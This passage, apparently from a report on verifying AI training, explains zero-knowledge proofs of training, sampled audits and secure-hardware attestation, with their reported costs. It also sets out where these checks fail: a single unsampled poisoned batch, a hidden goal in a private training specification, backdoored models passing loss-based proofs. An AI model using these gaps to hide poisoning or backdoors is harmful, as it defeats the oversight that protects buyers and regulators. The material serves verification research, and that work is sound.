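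$$\tilde{C}(u,v) = \sum_{w} \tilde{A}(u,w)\,\tilde{B}(w,v)$$

where the tildes mark formulas that extend each matrix beyond its own entries, as $a$ and $b$ did for the row and column. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, this equation almost certainly fails.

The plain protocol reveals some information about the private numbers, so practical systems hide the polynomials. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the contractor can also compute the random numbers from a hash of its own messages instead of waiting for the agency. Anyone can then check the proof later.

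### Non-linear functions

Neural networks also use functions that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, such as the exponentials inside a language model. A lookup argument avoids calculating them by having the parties agree on a public table of every allowed input and its correct output. The contractor then proves that each pair it used is in the table.

Encode the contractor's pairs as numbers $s_1, \dots, s_D$ and the table's as $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and let $m_j$ count how often the contractor used entry $t_j$. The agency picks a random $\beta$, and the contractor proves that

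$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

If the contractor used $t_2$ twice and $t_5$ once, both sides equal $2/(\beta+t_2) + 1/(\beta+t_5)$. A pair with a wrong output adds a fraction to the left side that cannot appear on the right, so the two sides differ for almost every $\beta$.

For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, Sun and colleagues found a method that needs no such table of outputs. The trainer commits to the absolute value $Z'$ of each input $Z$ and to a bit $S$, which is 1 if the input is positive. The output $A$ and the gradients $G$ then have to satisfy

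$$Z = Z'(2S-1), \qquad A = Z'S, \qquad G_Z = G_A S$$

For an input of $-3$, $Z'$ is 3 and $S$ is 0, so the output and the gradient passed back are zero. The trainer also has to prove that $S$ is either 0 or 1 and that $Z'$ isn't negative.

Because the trainer commits to these values at every layer, it no longer has to prove the layers in order. zkDL, a system by Sun and colleagues, stacks similar calculations from many layers and training steps, then proves them together.

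### Joining the steps into one proof

Proving that each step is valid doesn't prove the whole training run, since the contractor could take the steps from different runs. Each proof therefore has to refer to commitments to the weights before step $i$, the dataset, and the weights after step $i$. The agency checks that each step's final weight commitment equals the next step's initial one, that the first weight commitment matches the agreed starting weights, and that the last matches the delivered model.

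Checking thousands of proofs would still be tedious. In Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, each new proof shows that the latest step was done correctly and that the previous proof was valid, so the agency needs only the last one. However long the training lasted, that proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check.

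### What the proofs cost

Early work dealt with very simple models. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, proved the training of a logistic regression, which has one weight per input feature, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Later systems reached neural networks and then the fine-tuning of language models:

| System | What the proof covers | Reported proving time |
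|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' protocol | A logistic regression | Under 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation on the data |
| zkDL | One step of an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, on 64 pictures | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One step of the image network VGG-11 with 10 million weights, on 16 pictures | 15 to 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a language model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |

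These times aren't directly comparable. zkDL runs on a graphics processor, and its proofs grow slowly as they cover more steps, while Kaizen does extra computation to keep the final proof the same size. An early version of the Kaizen paper gives 22 minutes per step, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15.

The GPT-2 run from Choi and colleagues' experiments took 18,000 steps. At 15 minutes each, proving that many steps one after another would take

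$$\frac{18{,}000 \times 15}{60 \times 24} \approx 188 \text{ days}$$

or 275 days at 22 minutes. Even this is far too optimistic for GPT-2, which has about 12 times as many weights as VGG-11 and processed half a million tokens per step instead of 16 pictures. Many machines could prove different steps at the same time, but this would shorten the wait without reducing the bill.

VeriLoRA (formerly zkLoRA) can handle much larger models because LoRA adjusts only a small set of added weights. The base model stays fixed, so the trainer commits to it once and reuses the commitment. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, ran the system on a model with 7 billion weights. Wang also co-wrote the VeriLoRA paper. With 2,048 tokens of text, proving one step took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself, and verification took 40 seconds. The published estimate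 was a slowdown of about 1,000 times.

This might be tolerable for the agency's contractor, since a fine-tuning job of 1,000 such steps would need about three days of proving on one processor. But the proof would cover only the fine-tuning, not the history of the base model.

### Proving that a model is close to the best one

Some researchers avoid proving the training steps. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that the finished weights are close to the optimal weights for the committed dataset, so the size of the statement to prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

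This is possible for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl and has no misleading dips. If the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, a standard inequality bounds the distance between the trained weights $w$ and the best weights $w^*$:

$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{\mu}$$

A small gradient at the finished weights is therefore enough to show that they are nearly optimal, whatever route the training took.

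Besides saving time, the method was meant to limit how much a trainer could bias the model by picking a seed, which a proof of the training steps would not reveal. The seed can have little effect if all acceptable models must lie close to the same optimum. However, the loss of a deep network has many minima, so the method doesn't apply to the agency's language model. It also can't detect poisoned data, because a poisoned dataset has an optimum too.

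### Whether anyone could prove a frontier run

An earlier analysis estimated that proving the training of a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable, would multiply the work by about 500,000. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this overhead comes from the usual approach rather than from a limit on zero-knowledge proofs. They propose proving only a random sample of the calculations and checking the floating-point arithmetic that the processors actually performed.

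Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the procedure. During training, its processors hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while a device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between machines. Without this device, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor later picks a step and some positions within it. The trainer repeats the calculation and proves that the chosen values match the hashes and follow from one another.

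The proof can't use the ordinary sumcheck protocol, because floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. It recalculates single entries of each matrix product instead, usually 4,605 of them. If a share $f$ of the entries is wrong, the check misses the error with probability

$$(1-f)^{4605}$$

The probability that the check misses the errors is about $10^{-20}$ when 1% of the entries are wrong, 1% when 0.1% are wrong, and 63% when 0.01% are wrong.

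Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost of proofs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that training costs $100 million. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost $14,000. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion. They instead propose proving ten complete steps and running 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total. Training would also cost 2% to 10% more, mainly because the processors would have to add numbers in a fixed order to make every calculation exactly repeatable.

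The overhead of making training repeatable was 1.6% to 8.2%, measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors. The proving costs were calculated for a system that has not been built. If the real proofs were ten times as expensive as calculated, the checks would cost about $3.3 million, which a developer with a $100 million training budget could probably still afford.

The more serious doubts are about whether the system would work. Peigné and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. They think the riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, which calculates gradients from the last layer to the first, in floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a language model with even a million weights. zkDL and Kaizen reached 10 million weights, but in fixed-point arithmetic. A fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation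 in floating-point arithmetic would force a redesign.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that faulty hardware would silently cause between 100 and 1,000 random errors during such a run. An honest trainer could fail a check because of one of these errors, and a dishonest trainer could blame a deliberate change on a faulty chip. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token.

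Even a working version would share the main weakness of partial re-execution. An auditor who checks ten complete steps out of 100,000 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of checking any particular step, and the smaller checks examine only a fraction of a step. A trainer who cheated on only one batch would probably escape detection. Peigné and colleagues describe a chain of commitments from the first weights to the last, but the auditor has proof only of the links it challenged.

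The design is much better at catching large-scale data addition. If the trainer used $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, then $Q$ random checks of the input catch it with probability

$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

An auditor needs seven checks for a 99% chance of catching a doubling of the data, and 49 for the same chance of catching an extra 10%. But if a trainer secretly added the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' largest experiment, which made up 0.00016% of the tokens there, the auditor would need nearly three million checks by the same formula.

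This suits the main application Peigné and colleagues have in mind, which is enforcing laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A developer would have to hide a lot of extra training to appear to stay under such a threshold. Each step's proof could update a running total of computation and fail if the total passed the declared limit.

Their proposal also keeps the trainer's specification private, whereas a proof of training normally makes the procedure public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. Developers would welcome the secrecy, but the agency's contractor could write a hidden goal into the specification and still prove that it followed the specification. To rule this out, the agency would have to read the specification or demand a separate proof that it contains no hidden goal.

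Xia and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to doubt that faster hardware will soon make complete proofs quick to produce. They found that no single operation dominates the work, so speeding one up mostly moves the bottleneck. One design they review made sumcheck about eight times faster, but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster. Their own four successive improvements to an existing system for proving a language model's output reduced the total time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

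They too see promise in committing to everything during training and proving only a sample later, and they cite Peigné and colleagues' blueprint as a research agenda. To avoid waiting for that research, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning a sample of the calculations on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature.

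### Different statements under the name "proof of training"

Researchers use "proof of training" and similar names for statements that differ a great deal:

| What the verifier learns | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The committed weights result from the agreed steps on the committed data | zkDL, Kaizen | The dataset is pirated or poisoned, the trainer chose a convenient seed, or the starting model has a hidden history |
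| A chosen function of the committed data and weights has a certain value | ZkAudit | Anything that the function doesn't test |
| The committed weights reach a certain loss on the auditor's text | zkLLMPoT | The training data and procedure could be anything, and the model could have a backdoor |

A complete proof of the training computation would expose a contractor that billed for a million documents but used only 600,000. It would also expose a contractor that added a leaked acceptance test to a single batch, which sampling would probably miss. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a scheme of this kind for fine-tuning. The proof fails if the trainer swaps in a forbidden record, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting.

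The agency receives the weights, so it can confirm that they match the proof. A customer who sees only a model's answers can't do this, so the contractor could prove the training of one model and serve another. The customer would also need a proof that each answer came from the model whose training was proved. According to Xia and colleagues, one system takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

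In ZkAudit, the trainer first proves that it trained on the committed data. A user then sends a function, such as one that searches the dataset for a copyrighted work, and the trainer proves what the function returns. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of such an audit at as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

Unlike Sun and Zhang's proof of data quality, ZkAudit lets the agency choose its test after the contractor has committed to the data and can no longer adjust it. Even so, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that their system "does not protect against data poisoning attacks". The agency would have to think of a function that recognises the 250 planted pages, and if it could do that, it would already have most of what it needs to find them. Each answer also reveals something about the private data, so the contractor may reasonably limit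 the number of questions it answers.

zkLLMPoT is a proof of training only in name, because neither the training data nor the training steps are part of what it proves. Liang and colleagues regard proving every step as impractical for large language models, so they examine the outcome instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. The order prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the auditor's choice.

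The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. For 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification took under half a second. These figures cover only the network's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured individually, so a complete proof would take longer.

The agency could use this to confirm that the model answers new questions about welfare rules well. But a model trained on the pirated archive would also pass, as would a backdoored model unless the questions contained the trigger. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also look for memorisation by asking for the loss on a particular text. The proof would guarantee that the loss is correct, but the auditor would still find it hard to decide what a low loss means.

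All these guarantees also assume that the software implements the mathematics correctly. In the version of one public system that Xia and colleagues modified for their tests, the proof wasn't tied to the values of the model's weights, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

### Attestation by secure hardware

The agency could instead trust a chip. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including from the computer's owner. Allen and colleagues explain that it can keep both the program and its data confidential. The chip can also report to outsiders what it is running, which is called attestation. It usually works like this:

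1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the program and of the low-level software beneath it. This hash is the "measurement".
3. The agency sends a fresh random number, so that the contractor can't reuse an old report. The chip signs this number and the measurement, along with any results that the program supplies, such as the root of the dataset and a hash of the final weights.
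4. The agency checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it approved.

If everything matches and the chip is secure, the agency knows that the approved program read the committed dataset and produced those weights. Kaizen establishes nearly the same thing, but requires fixed-point arithmetic and months of proving. The same pirated or poisoned documents would pass either check. The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless.

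The two methods differ in whom the agency has to trust. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions, while an attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer, which issues the keys and designs the isolation, and on the developers of the software inside the protected area. A public agency that buys a model from a small contractor may be willing to trust a large chipmaker. Peigné and colleagues, who are more concerned with treaties between countries, object that only a handful of companies make such chips. A government might not trust a rival's supplier. Peigné and colleagues estimate that developing special chips for verification would take six to ten years.

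The contractor can use trusted hardware to check parts of the job instead of running all of it there. Xia and colleagues describe a system that fine-tunes a model on ordinary processors, commits to the values that pass between blocks of the network, and later reruns randomly chosen blocks in trusted hardware. This made training 11% to 36% slower. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples. At that rate, one pass over a million samples of similar length would fill roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

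Attestation can also strengthen the network witness in Peigné and colleagues' design. They prefer a physical device that the auditor installs on the cables. Until such devices are standard, the trainer's own network cards could hash the traffic and sign the results, although a corrupt supplier or tampered firmware could defeat this check. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card hashes only about 10 gigabytes per second, which is barely enough for a large cluster. Neither the device nor the cards can capture traffic between processors inside one machine, and Nvidia's secure mode can't yet hash that traffic fast enough.

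Researchers have repeatedly shown that people with physical access to a machine can sometimes extract a secure chip's keys or interfere with its memory. The contractor keeps the machines in its own building, so the agency might require training to take place in a data centre run by a third party. Secure hardware would still protect signing keys better than the obscured code in Training Witnesses.
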